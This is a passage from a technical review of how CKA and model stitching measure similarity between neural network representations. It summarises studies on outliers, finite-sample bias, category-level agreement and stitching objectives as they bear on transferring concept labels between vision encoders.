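In the last layer, CKA did not cross this threshold until 97% of the components had been removed, leaving about 23. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Two other measures crossed their thresholds earlier in the same test. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, crossed at about 85% of components removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA crossed at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

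This is direct evidence against the first step of the label-transfer argument, because sentiment became much harder to read from the layer while CKA stayed at a level typical of two ordinary copies of the same model. The exact percentages come from one layer of one language model and depend on a threshold that varies with how much the copies differ. The formula is not specific to text, but in a vision encoder the size of the effect would depend on the encoder's spectrum and on which components contain the concept.

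Deleting a component also lowers CKA less than replacing it, because a deleted component disappears from one of the two sums in the denominator, while a replaced one stays in both. In the $1/i$ model, deleting components 13 to 768 would leave CKA at $\sqrt{0.952}$, or about 0.98.

Ding and colleagues then ran a broader version with ten copies of BERT, each cut down to 14 different sizes. They tested whether representations that a measure placed further from the best one also differed more from it in probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for the weighted CCA. When the representations differed in layer depth instead, CKA had the highest correlations, 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks. So CKA tracks some changes in what a probe can read, but it did worst of the three measures on the reductions in size, which resemble losing a minor concept.

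Ding and colleagues found weaker results for image models. They trained 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the networks' activations on ordinary test images. They then checked whether these distances predicted differences in accuracy on 19 kinds of corrupted images, such as noisy ones. The average rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance. For these networks, similar activations on ordinary images barely predicted similar accuracy on corrupted ones.

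### Optimising random data towards a high score

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a real dataset. As they did so, they checked what information a linear classifier could decode from the artificial data. If a high score guaranteed that certain information was present, that information would have to appear before the score became high.

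The real datasets were electrode recordings from monkeys in five experiments. In one, the monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. The information of interest was which of the two they were attending to, as it was in a second dot experiment. In the other three, it was the direction of a reaching movement, the category of an object, or the difference between texture and noise.

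High scores did not guarantee that this information was present. In one of the dot experiments, data optimised for CKA scored nearly 1, the maximum, but the classifier's accuracy on that data never came close to its accuracy on the recordings. Linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation gave the same result.

Cloos and colleagues also looked for a threshold separating good scores from bad ones. They counted a score as good once the classifier's accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its accuracy on the recordings. In one dataset, the scores that met this standard ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. They also varied between datasets for the same measure. With a normalised form of Procrustes distance, a score of 0.5 was enough in one dot experiment, but the other required more than 0.8. A rule such as "a CKA above 0.9 means that the models share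 their concepts" therefore has no general basis.

Consistent with the formula, the artificial data picked up the largest component of the recordings first and the smaller ones later. The smaller components appeared at much higher scores when the target was CKA than when it was Procrustes distance. When the researchers swapped the recordings for random data with the same variances, the curves hardly changed, so the variances largely determined the order. The researchers also replaced single components of the five datasets with noise of equal variance, and CKA fell in proportion to the square of the component's variance, as equation 14 implies.

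The artificial data was not trained on any task, and a real vision encoder is unlikely to match another model's large components while containing nothing else. The experiment shows that this can happen when a score is high, but not how often it happens in trained networks. Cloos and colleagues also note that some of the behaviour may come from the optimisation procedure rather than the measures. For some datasets, the optimised data encoded the task information better than the recordings did, and this remains unexplained. Removing the smallest components from the recordings, in case they were noise, did not account for it.

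### Trained, memorising and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues found high CKA values between real networks that had learned very different things. They used three copies of a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10, trained another on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left the third untrained.

In the early layers, the three networks had relatively high CKA values with one another, averaged over five random seeds, whether or not they started from the same random weights. But the filters in the first two layers, which are small patterns matched against each part of the image, looked drastically different. That is weak evidence by itself, because filters that look different can still contain the same information in rotated form. Davari and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on each layer, and the accuracies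 confirmed that the features were not equally useful.

This seems to conflict with Kornblith and colleagues, who reported that untrained networks are much less similar to trained ones than trained ones are to each other. The two studies used different network designs, and the networks of Davari and colleagues had unusually large filters in the first two layers. Both findings can also be true, because the score between a trained and an untrained network can be high and still be lower than the score between two trained networks. Similarity between the input images also raises early-layer scores for any pair of networks.

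Anyone who cites a CKA value as evidence of shared concepts should therefore also report the value for an untrained copy. The result matters less for label transfer between final layers, where most alignment maps operate, because the high values that Davari and colleagues report are for early layers.

### The case for large components

One defence of CKA's dependence on large components is that they are the ones worth comparing. Kornblith and colleagues argue that large components recur in networks trained from different random starting weights, and that the distances they determine between images are useful in practice. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that a feature's variance affects whether a model will use it when trained on a further classification task, so to that extent variance reflects something about behaviour.

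Measures that give small components equal weight can also give misleading results. When Ding and colleagues compared two copies of BERT using the weighted version of CCA, the seventh layers of the two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did not have this problem. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to minor components, and that CCA gives this noise too much weight.

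CKA and linear probes also agreed in one of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments. They made a network eight times deeper than the original and found that more than half of its layers had high CKA with the last layer. Probes showed that classification accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the extra layers were adding little.

In some applications the weighting hardly changes the conclusion. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured alignment between brain regions and models with both CKA and RSA, the related method based on distances. CKA gave higher values in a region of higher-level visual cortex and lower ones in early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. Across regions, however, the two measures correlated at 0.91.

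High CKA can therefore support the transfer of coarse labels. If two encoders have a high CKA on a varied set of photographs, and the difference between indoor and outdoor scenes accounts for much of the variance in the labelled encoder, the other very probably separates indoor from outdoor photographs too. In the $1/i$ model, replacing the second component alone would reduce CKA from 1 to 0.85, so a score of 0.95 is good evidence that the other encoder has something like it. Even for such a component, CKA measures only how closely the two encoders match on the images compared, so one could be responding to sky and the other to furniture. A later section covers exactly what a score near 1 proves.

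High linear CKA gives much less support for transferring the names of fine concepts than the names of categories. Kornblith and colleagues found that the components shared by two CIFAR-10 networks were mainly the largest ones. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. A name such as "striped" or "broad bill" describes differences within or across categories, and those ten dimensions may contain little of that information. However, their method is sensitive to variance, and a slight overlap with a dominant component can hide a minor one that the networks share, so the networks may share more than the ten dimensions it detected.

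More encouragingly, when they computed CKA separately within each category and averaged the results, the values were similar to those for all the images together. This suggests that the networks agree on more than how to separate the ten categories. But within a category, linear CKA still gives the most weight to the dimensions with the most variance. Among photographs of birds, background and pose might well account for most of the variance, so two encoders could score highly by agreeing on both and still differ on the shape of the bill.

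Small components vary more between networks, but this does not help someone who wants to name a feature in one network. If the variation is noise, there is nothing to name. If it reflects real concepts that only some networks learn, transferred labels are most likely to be wrong for those concepts, which also have the least effect on CKA.

The size of that effect can be calculated in advance from the labelled model's eigenvalues. If a concept lies mainly along component $k$, a second model that lacked this component but otherwise matched the first would lose about $\lambda_k^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ from its score, by Cloos and colleagues' formula for replacing a single component. If the concept is spread over several components and the second model lacks all of them, the corresponding terms add up. In the $1/i$ model, component 50 has 0.28% of the variance, and a model that lacked only this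 component would still have a CKA of 0.9998.

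## How outliers and the choice of images change CKA

A CKA value is specific to two models and one set of images. The eigenvalues that weight the score come from activation tables with one row per image, so a different set of images gives different eigenvalues and usually a different score. A few unusual images can raise or lower the score substantially. The score also depends on the number of images and the variety of things they show.

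### Moving one group of images

Shifting every image's activations by the same amount has no effect on CKA, because centering cancels the shift. Shifting only some of them can lower the score drastically, and Davari and colleagues worked out by how much. They start from a centered activation table $X$ and make a copy in which a set $S$, containing a fraction $\rho$ of the images, stays where it is. All the other images move a distance $c$ in the same direction $v$. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

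$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)} .$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the unmoved images, and $\mathrm{PR}(X)$ is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimensions from the previous section.

The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ depends only on the proportion of images that stay put. It is 1 if half of them do and 1/9 if a tenth do. The middle fraction is the squared distance from the overall average to the unmoved group's average, divided by the squared distance from the overall average to a typical image. It is small if the moved and unmoved groups overlapped before the move. The square root is about 3 for a representation with 10 effective dimensions and 10 for one with 100.

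The direction $v$ does not appear in the formula. Once $c$ is large, the copy's dominant component depends only on which group an image belongs to, so CKA measures how much of the original geometry follows the same split. The limit can be high if the groups were originally far apart, but it is close to 0 for an arbitrary split.

Such a shift doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to $v$. An alignment map can also remove the shift by giving $v$ zero weight, and it still recovers everything in $X$ except the part along $v$. A low CKA between two encoders is therefore weak evidence that labels won't transfer.

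Davari and colleagues first checked the result on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, then moved one cube's points away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes stayed separate, but CKA between the data before and after the move fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for these data. Replacing the linear kernel with an RBF kernel helped only when the RBF kernel was very narrow, and at that width it captures little beyond each point's closest neighbours.

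They then took the activations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images from the last layer before a network's output. A linear classifier separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. When they moved one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries, CKA with the original activations fell close to 0, but a single classifier still got more than 90% of the images right on both the original and the altered activations.

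Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to move much farther. For one outlier, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is about $1/n$, so the limit is tiny. The distance needed to lower the score depends on the number of images. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 10, one image would have to lie roughly 56 times as far from the average as a typical image to lower an otherwise perfect score to 0.71.

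Extra activity that has nothing to do with the task can lower CKA too. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task differently from a reference network, so they penalised similarity to it. They rejected CKA as the penalty because a network can push it arbitrarily close to 0 by adding irrelevant dimensions to its activity while still implementing the reference solution. Instead, they penalised how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the reference network's, because extra dimensions can't lower that measure. An alignment map from an unlabelled model to a labelled one predicts in the same direction, so it could succeed even when the unlabelled model has many extra features that bring CKA near 0.

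### Training a network towards a chosen score

Davari and colleagues also showed that a network's CKA scores can change a lot while its accuracy hardly changes. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map they had chosen, which is a grid of the CKA scores between every pair of layers in the network.

The original network classified 85.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 85.5% after training to raise CKA between all pairs of layers and 85.4% after training to lower it. Training toward five joke targets, including CKA maps shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin, left accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. Average accuracy on corrupted images also changed little, from 66.0% to between 65.5% and 66.0% for the networks with raised or lowered scores. Lowering the scores had a larger effect in a small vision transformer,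 where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.2%.

The training objective did not specify how to change the activations, so Davari and colleagues examined the network with raised scores. In its last hidden layer, some images from one class had moved far away from all the other images. This displacement came with higher CKA, whereas the shifts in their theorem lower it. CKA probably rose because other layers displaced the same images, which would give the layers a large component in common.

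These networks were constructed deliberately. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA or earlier work that used it, and that some of the shifts they study may not occur in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with downloaded pretrained models. Label transfer usually involves such models.

### Outliers that two representations share

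Ordinary training can produce similar outliers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studies networks that are very deep or wide for the amount of training data. In these networks, long runs of consecutive layers have very high CKA with one another and show up as bright blocks in a CKA map.

The blocks came from a small group of images, which Nguyen and colleagues call dominant datapoints. Some of these images scored orders of magnitude higher than the median image on the first principal component. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds in an otherwise identical network trained from a different random seed. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, and solid white images did the same in the second.

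When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Neighbouring layers in a network shared dominant images, which raised the CKA between them. Two networks with different seeds had different dominant images, and the layers in one network's block scored as highly dissimilar to those in the other's.

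A shared outlier can produce a high score between representations that have nothing else in common. Suppose two models each give 1,000 images 100 random, independent activations, with no relation between the models. Now let both models place the same image much further from the average than the rest, in any direction. Approximate arithmetic gives these scores:

| Distance of the shared image from the average, relative to a typical image | Linear CKA |
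|---|---|
| 1 (no outlier) | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

With activations of variance 1, a typical image has a squared length of 100. If the outlier is $k$ times as long, its inner product with itself is $100k^2$ in both models. CKA multiplies these two inner products, which adds $10^4k^4$ to a numerator of about $10^7$. The denominator starts at about $1.1 \times 10^8$ and grows by the same $10^4k^4$ plus a smaller term, $2 \times 10^5k^2$. At $k = 20$, the outlier adds $1.6 \times 10^9$ to both the numerator and the denominator, much more than all the other terms combined.

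No concept corresponds between these two models, and their CKA score is 0.9 only because of one image out of a thousand. Removing that image would bring the score back to 0.09. It's easy to check real encoders for this by recomputing CKA without the images that have the largest activations. Scores for single images, covered in a later section, can help find those images.

These findings don't establish how common such outliers are in the encoders used for label transfer. The networks Nguyen and colleagues studied were large relative to their training sets, and the blocks weakened when training started from a pretrained network. Encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images may therefore be less prone to this effect.

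### Too few images for the number of features

The score of 0.09 in the first row of the table is also misleading, because the two models are unrelated and should score 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for this error. For two unrelated random tables with $n$ images and $p_1$ and $p_2$ features, CKA is about

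$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1 + n + 1} \cdot \frac{p_2}{p_2 + n + 1}} .$$

With 100 features in each model and 1,000 images, this is $100/1101$, or 0.09. With 2,048 features in each model, it is 0.67 for 1,000 images and 0.17 for 10,000.

The error comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, which holds each image's inner product with itself. These entries are positive in every model, so multiplying corresponding diagonal entries from two models always adds to the score. The off-diagonal products for unrelated models are as often negative as positive and largely cancel. Only $n$ of the $n^2$ entries are on the diagonal, so its influence shrinks as the number of images grows.

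Real encoders have correlated features of unequal variance, so the participation ratio is a better guide to the bias than the number of columns. Two unrelated encoders like the $1/i$ model from the previous section, which has a participation ratio of about 32, would score about 0.03 on 1,000 images and about 0.39 on the 50 validation images that ImageNet has for each category. The bias is therefore usually small in a comparison over a large photo collection, but it can be serious within one category.

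The debiased estimator sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adjusts the centering to match. If $a_{ij}$ are the entries of a Gram matrix with its diagonal already at zero, the new off-diagonal entries are

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l} a_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k} a_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l} a_{kl} .$$

Debiased CKA is the cosine between two such matrices. It stays around 0 for unrelated models and can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues had already described it in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues point out that researchers kept publishing uncorrected scores.

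They tested the correction by comparing two image-recognition networks with brain recordings, including scans of people looking at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the correct pictures than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was about 0 for shuffled scans and for random numbers, and small but positive for the correct pairing in several brain regions. It also recovered a known pattern that ordinary CKA had obscured, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers.

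Shuffling also works as a control for image encoders. Maniparambil and colleagues got a score near 0 with shuffled captions, so finite-sample bias can't explain their result.

Debiasing also removes the effect of a single shared outlier, because that image's inner product with itself lies on the diagonal. In the example above, the debiased score would be close to 0 even at $k = 20$. But debiasing fails if outliers resemble one another. Suppose both models place the same two images at twenty times the typical distance, and within each model those two images point in the same direction. Their large inner product is off the diagonal, so the debiased score would be about 0.9. The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found point in similar directions, and the blocks appeared in their results even though they used a debiased estimator.

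Bias can also create the appearance of a trend. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models represent the world more similarly as they get better at their tasks. But when researchers at EPFL calibrated similarity scores against a baseline for unrelated representations, CKA's tendency to rise with model scale largely disappeared. They attribute the earlier trend to the models' width and depth. Depth matters when someone reports the best score across many pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. To correct for this, the researchers calibrate the best score itself.

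### Agreement on categories

Even with enough images and no outliers, a high CKA score may mean only that two models sort images into the same categories. *Dogs aren’t Cars*, a paper from a 2026 workshop on representational alignment, argues that CKA does not distinguish this from agreement about individual images. According to the paper, when the images span many categories, CKA measures whether both models are good at the task more than whether they represent images similarly.

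To see why, split the centered activations into $X = M + W$, where $M$ replaces each image's activations with the average for its category and $W$ is what remains. The Gram matrix becomes

$$XX^\top = MM^\top + MW^\top + WM^\top + WW^\top .$$

If the categories are far apart, $MM^\top$ dominates. If all the images come from one category, centering makes $M$ zero and only $WW^\top$ is left.

CKA can be much higher over all images than within a single category. In a hypothetical case, two models process many images from ten equally common categories. Their category averages are arranged identically, with equal variance along nine dimensions. Within each category, the two models' activations are unrelated and spread evenly over 100 dimensions. Differences between category averages account for half the variance, and variation within categories accounts for the other half. CKA is then about 0.92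 over all the images but 0 within any one category. A feature that varies within categories, such as one for stripes or bill shape, would have no counterpart in the other model.

The Re-Align workshop ran a challenge that tested real encoders. Entrants in one track had to find 1,000 images on which a suite of vision models disagreed most, as measured by CKA. They could choose from ImageNet's validation photographs and ObjectNet, another collection of object photographs. The workshop paper *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only dogs and their wild relatives. It began with 6,250 photographs from 125 ImageNet categories, 118 of them dog breeds. A search using 25 stand-in models then selected the 1,000 that lowered CKA most. Across the challenge's roughly 141 models, the average CKA between pairs was 0.446.

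That number doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from using only dogs and how much came from the search, because the entry gives no score for 1,000 random dogs or 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. A competing entry, Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, did almost as well without using a single category. Its 700 ObjectNet and 300 ImageNet photographs brought the average down to 0.455. Searching for images that models disagree about is evidently enough to get a low score.

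*Dogs aren't Cars* also claims that restricting the images to dogs removes the categorical signal entirely, but some agreement on categories probably remains. Although the restriction removes the difference between dogs and cars, each breed is its own ImageNet category, and a model trained on ImageNet learns to tell breeds apart. The winning entry describes the ordinary form of CKA. If it used that form, finite-sample bias may also account for part of the 0.446.

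Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA within CIFAR-10 categories was similar to CKA over all the images, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, their networks shared one design and differed only in their random starting weights, while the challenge included convolutional networks, transformers and models trained on image-text pairs. Label transfer typically involves models that differ in design and training, so high agreement within categories between near-identical networks offers little reassurance.

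The challenge's other track asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. The winners, who also won the dog-breed track, report in Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* that their search selected small convolutional networks, which scored 0.759, against 0.556 for the organisers' baseline. They had expected vision transformers to be the most similar to one another, but their best all-transformer set did much worse on their own test images, and they did not submit it.

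They suggest that small networks lack the capacity to develop representations of their own and rely on what any competent classifier must learn. Neither entry tests this by varying capacity alone, and the organisers say they reviewed the entries lightly. If the explanation is right, the pairs of models with the highest scores may have the fewest fine-grained features to label.

### What to report beside a CKA value

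Even switching between two ordinary image collections can change CKA. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that similarity on one dataset need not carry over to another. They found that a model's training objective largely determines how consistent its similarity to other models is across datasets. A CKA value measured on ImageNet is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how similar two encoders will be on medical scans or street scenes.

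Anyone who offers a CKA value in support of label transfer should name the images, how many there were, how many categories they covered, and which layers and which estimator produced the score. A few further numbers cost little to compute:

| Additional score | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, and CKA after shuffling the images in one model | Too few images for the number of features |
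| CKA without the 1% of images that have the largest activations in either model | Outliers, whether the models share them or not |
| Average debiased CKA within categories | Agreement limited to categories |
| CKA on a second collection, close to the intended use | Dependence on one set of images |
| A different measure, such as Procrustes distance | Dependence on how CKA weights components |

The last row follows Davari and colleagues' advice to use several measures and relate each result to the kind of similarity that the measure captures.

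Suppose two encoders have a CKA of 0.90 on 10,000 varied photographs and 0.01 after shuffling. Removing the 1% of images with the largest activations lowers the score to 0.85, and the average score within categories is 0.30. The shuffled score rules out finite-sample bias, and outliers explain little of the result. But most of the agreement is about categories, so the score gives some support for transferring a label like "dog" and very little for transferring "striped" or "broad bill".

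## How a stitching layer is trained and what it has to preserve

Model stitching tests whether one network, the receiver, can use the activations of another, the sender. CKA doesn't measure this. High accuracy in the stitched network shows that the stitching layer preserved the information the receiver needs for its task, which for most tasks is much less than the sender encoded.

### The procedure

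Both networks are already trained, and their weights stay frozen. The experimenter picks a layer in each, keeps the sender's layers up to and including the chosen one and the receiver's layers after the chosen one, and puts a small trainable layer, the stitch, between them. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid with one vector for each position in the image. The usual stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the vector at every position. Between two layers with 512 channels each, the stitch has about 263,000 parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in a ResNet-18. In a vision transformer, the stitch applies the same affine map to every image patch's vector.

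The experimenter then trains the stitch on the receiver's task and measures the combined network's accuracy on new images. Let $f_{\le i}$ be the sender up to layer $i$, $g_{>j}$ the receiver after layer $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the error rate. The stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j} \circ s \circ f_{\le i}\big) - \mathcal{L}(g) ,$$

where $s$ ranges over the permitted stitches. If the receiver's own error is 7% and the stitched network's error is 9%, the penalty is two percentage points. It is negative if the stitched network does better than the receiver did alone.

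Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to test whether differently trained networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early convolutional network with an error of 43% on ImageNet. When they passed another network's activations to it unchanged, the error was over 99%, because the order and scale of the channels differ between networks. With a trained stitch after the first convolutional layer, the error was 43% for all three senders they tried. With one after the fifth, it was 50% for a sender also trained on ImageNet and 65% for one trained to recognise places. They concluded that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to the task.

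### The case for stitching over CKA

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that stitching reveals similarities that CKA misses. They stitched networks with the same basic design, mostly ResNets, that differed in one aspect of their training:

| Difference between the networks | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Penalty of at most 3 points | Varies, and can be 0 |
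| Training with or without labels | Penalty of at most 5 points | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| Sender trained on more images | Stitched network beats the receiver | Can be 0 |
| Sender has wider layers | Stitched network beats the receiver | Can be as low as 0.7 |

In the third row, the sender was trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and the receiver on 10,000. The receiver's later layers had never processed the sender's better activations, but the stitched network still classified more accurately than the receiver alone. CKA is symmetric, so it can show that two representations differ but not which is more useful.

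Bansal and colleagues also point out that irrelevant features can push CKA towards 0 but need not affect the stitching penalty, because the stitch can give them zero weight. If we add 1,000 columns of random noise to 100 uncorrelated features of the same variance, CKA between the original and extended feature sets is $\sqrt{100/1100}$, or about 0.30.

This advantage is also a weakness for label transfer, because the receiver's task determines which features count as irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a tradeoff of the method. If the receiver can tell a cat from a truck without using stripes, the stitching layer can discard a stripe feature with no more effect on task performance than discarding noise.

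One of their experiments suggests that networks keep details their labels don't require. They trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then stitched it into a network that recognised all ten categories. The first half of its layers worked about as well as those of a network trained on all ten. An untrained sender did badly, especially at deeper layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task by itself. But success at the very first layers means little. Hernandez and colleagues found that even an untrained sender can stitch well there, because the stitch can easily undo the effect of a layer or two of random weights.

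### Ten averages are enough

The clustering explanation that Smith and colleagues give for successful stitches can be made exact for late layers, where a stitch can succeed by preserving only the class. Let $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$ be the sender's average activations for ten classes, and let $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ be any ten points in the receiver's activation space. We want an affine map $z \mapsto Az + b$ that takes each $m_k$ to $t_k$. Subtracting the equation for class 10 from the others removes $b$ and leaves nine conditions:

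$$A(m_k - m_{10}) = t_k - t_{10}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 9 .$$

If the averages are affinely independent, these nine differences $m_k - m_{10}$ are linearly independent, so the conditions can't contradict one another. Make the differences the columns of a matrix $M$, and make the corresponding differences between targets the columns of $T$. Then

$$A = T(M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top, \qquad b = t_{10} - Am_{10}$$

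satisfies all the conditions. Because $T$ has only nine columns, the rank of $A$ is at most nine. If the sender's layer has 512 channels, at least 503 independent directions in it map to zero.

Individual images scatter around their class average. The map $A$ removes any scatter at right angles to the nine differences, however large, and rescales the rest. Let $t_k$ be the receiver's own activations for one photo of class $k$ that it classifies correctly. If the remaining scatter is small enough, every image of the class lands close enough to $t_k$ for the receiver to classify it correctly. The receiver then gets nearly the same input for every cat, so information about whether the sender's cat was striped, lying down or indoors can disappear completely without lowering the accuracy.

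This argument applies directly to layers that produce one vector per image. A 1×1 convolution treats every position the same way, so the class has to be readable at each position, and the receiver has to work with targets that are roughly the same across the grid. How much a stitch can discard also depends on the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rank can be as high as 999, about half of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's output. A task with many fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds, is therefore a stricter test than CIFAR-10.

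The derivation proves only that such a map exists, and a trained stitch may preserve much more. But training for accuracy rewards preserving only what the receiver's task needs. The next section covers stitches between networks that learned from different cues, such as colour and birdsong.

### Late layers stitched into early ones

Hernandez and colleagues stitched every ordered pair of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found the surprising pattern described earlier, in which a late layer can replace almost any earlier one. Accuracy was near 90% whenever the receiver's layer was no deeper than the sender's, relative to the depth of each network. A representation from the end of one network could therefore enter near the start of another and go through almost all the processing again. Stitching an early layer into a late one did not work well. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18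 and ResNet-34.

The rank argument explains both directions. A late layer has already separated the classes, so an affine map can send them to ten suitable points in an early layer of the receiver. Stitching from an early layer to a late one skips layers that help separate the classes, and an affine map can't replace those layers.

A successful late-to-early stitch is therefore poor evidence that the two layers represent images alike. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last block has a 4 by 4 grid of vectors and the first has a 32 by 32 grid. To connect them, Hernandez and colleagues copied each of the 16 vectors across an 8 by 8 square. Ordinary photos are unlikely to produce such blocky activations in an early layer, which normally contains fine detail.

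### Training for accuracy or for resemblance

The stitches described so far used task-loss matching, which adjusts the stitch until the final answer is correct. With $y$ as the correct class of image $x$ and $\ell$ as the classification loss, it minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(g_{>j}(s(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big) .$$

Direct matching ignores the final answer and trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations for the same image. It minimises the average of

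$$\lVert s(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

When a layer produces one vector per image, an affine stitch trained by direct matching is an alignment map from the unlabelled model (the sender) to the labelled model (the receiver). Its results are therefore more relevant to label transfer than results from task-loss matching.

The two objectives can favour different maps. Lenc and Vedaldi saw this when they trained a layer to compensate for turning images upside down. From AlexNet's third convolutional layer onwards, training for accuracy gave fewer classification errors, while fitting the activations reconstructed them more closely.

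Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the objectives on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between copies and also ran it within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method found the right layer:

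| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

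Task-loss matching often failed to identify a layer as most similar to itself, even though a stitch that changes nothing would be perfect there. This may be partly because many pairs of layers reach nearly the same accuracy, so tiny differences decide which ranks first. In that case accuracy can't tell the layers apart, which is just as serious a problem for a measure of similarity. No method did well at matching layers between transformers.

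Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiver layer to distinguish the layer's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. The detectors could usually separate the output of task-loss stitches from normal activations almost perfectly, even when the stitched network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. Activations from direct matching looked normal when accuracy was high.

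These results support the hacking hypothesis, which Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm by measuring distances between activations. A ResNet with the same grid size throughout behaved the same way, so differences in grid size are not the cause. This matters for labels because people usually work out what a feature means from its response to ordinary images. If a stitch feeds the receiver activations that no ordinary image produces, a feature labeled "striped" may respond to them for reasons unrelated to stripes.

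Balogh and Jelasity also repeated Ding and colleagues' component-deletion test, using image classifiers instead of BERT. Across three datasets and both network types, the rank correlation between the score and the loss in probe accuracy was 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA and 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching scored by accuracy. Direct matching had the stronger correlation in all six comparisons, so it was better at detecting the loss of information that a probe for the task needs.

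A directly matched stitch can still miss other information. Squared error gives the most weight to the receiver's high-variance components, so the stitch may reproduce a low-variance feature badly. If the receiver needs that feature for its task, accuracy falls. Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from directly matched stitches even after 30 rounds of training, compared with four for task-loss stitches, and they suspect that poorly reproduced low-variance features are the reason. If the task doesn't need the low-variance feature, as with a faint stripe feature in a network that classifies vehicles, reproducing it badly will have little effect on either squared error or accuracy.

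### Stitching CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2

The networks in these experiments were mostly small and trained on the same images, but label transfer usually involves large encoders trained separately on different data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched four such encoders, each with 24 layers: CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3. For the main test, they trained a new linear classifier on each network's output to sort satellite photos into 62 land-use categories. Without stitching, the classifier was right 46.7% of the time on DINOv2 and 53.5% on SigLIP 2.

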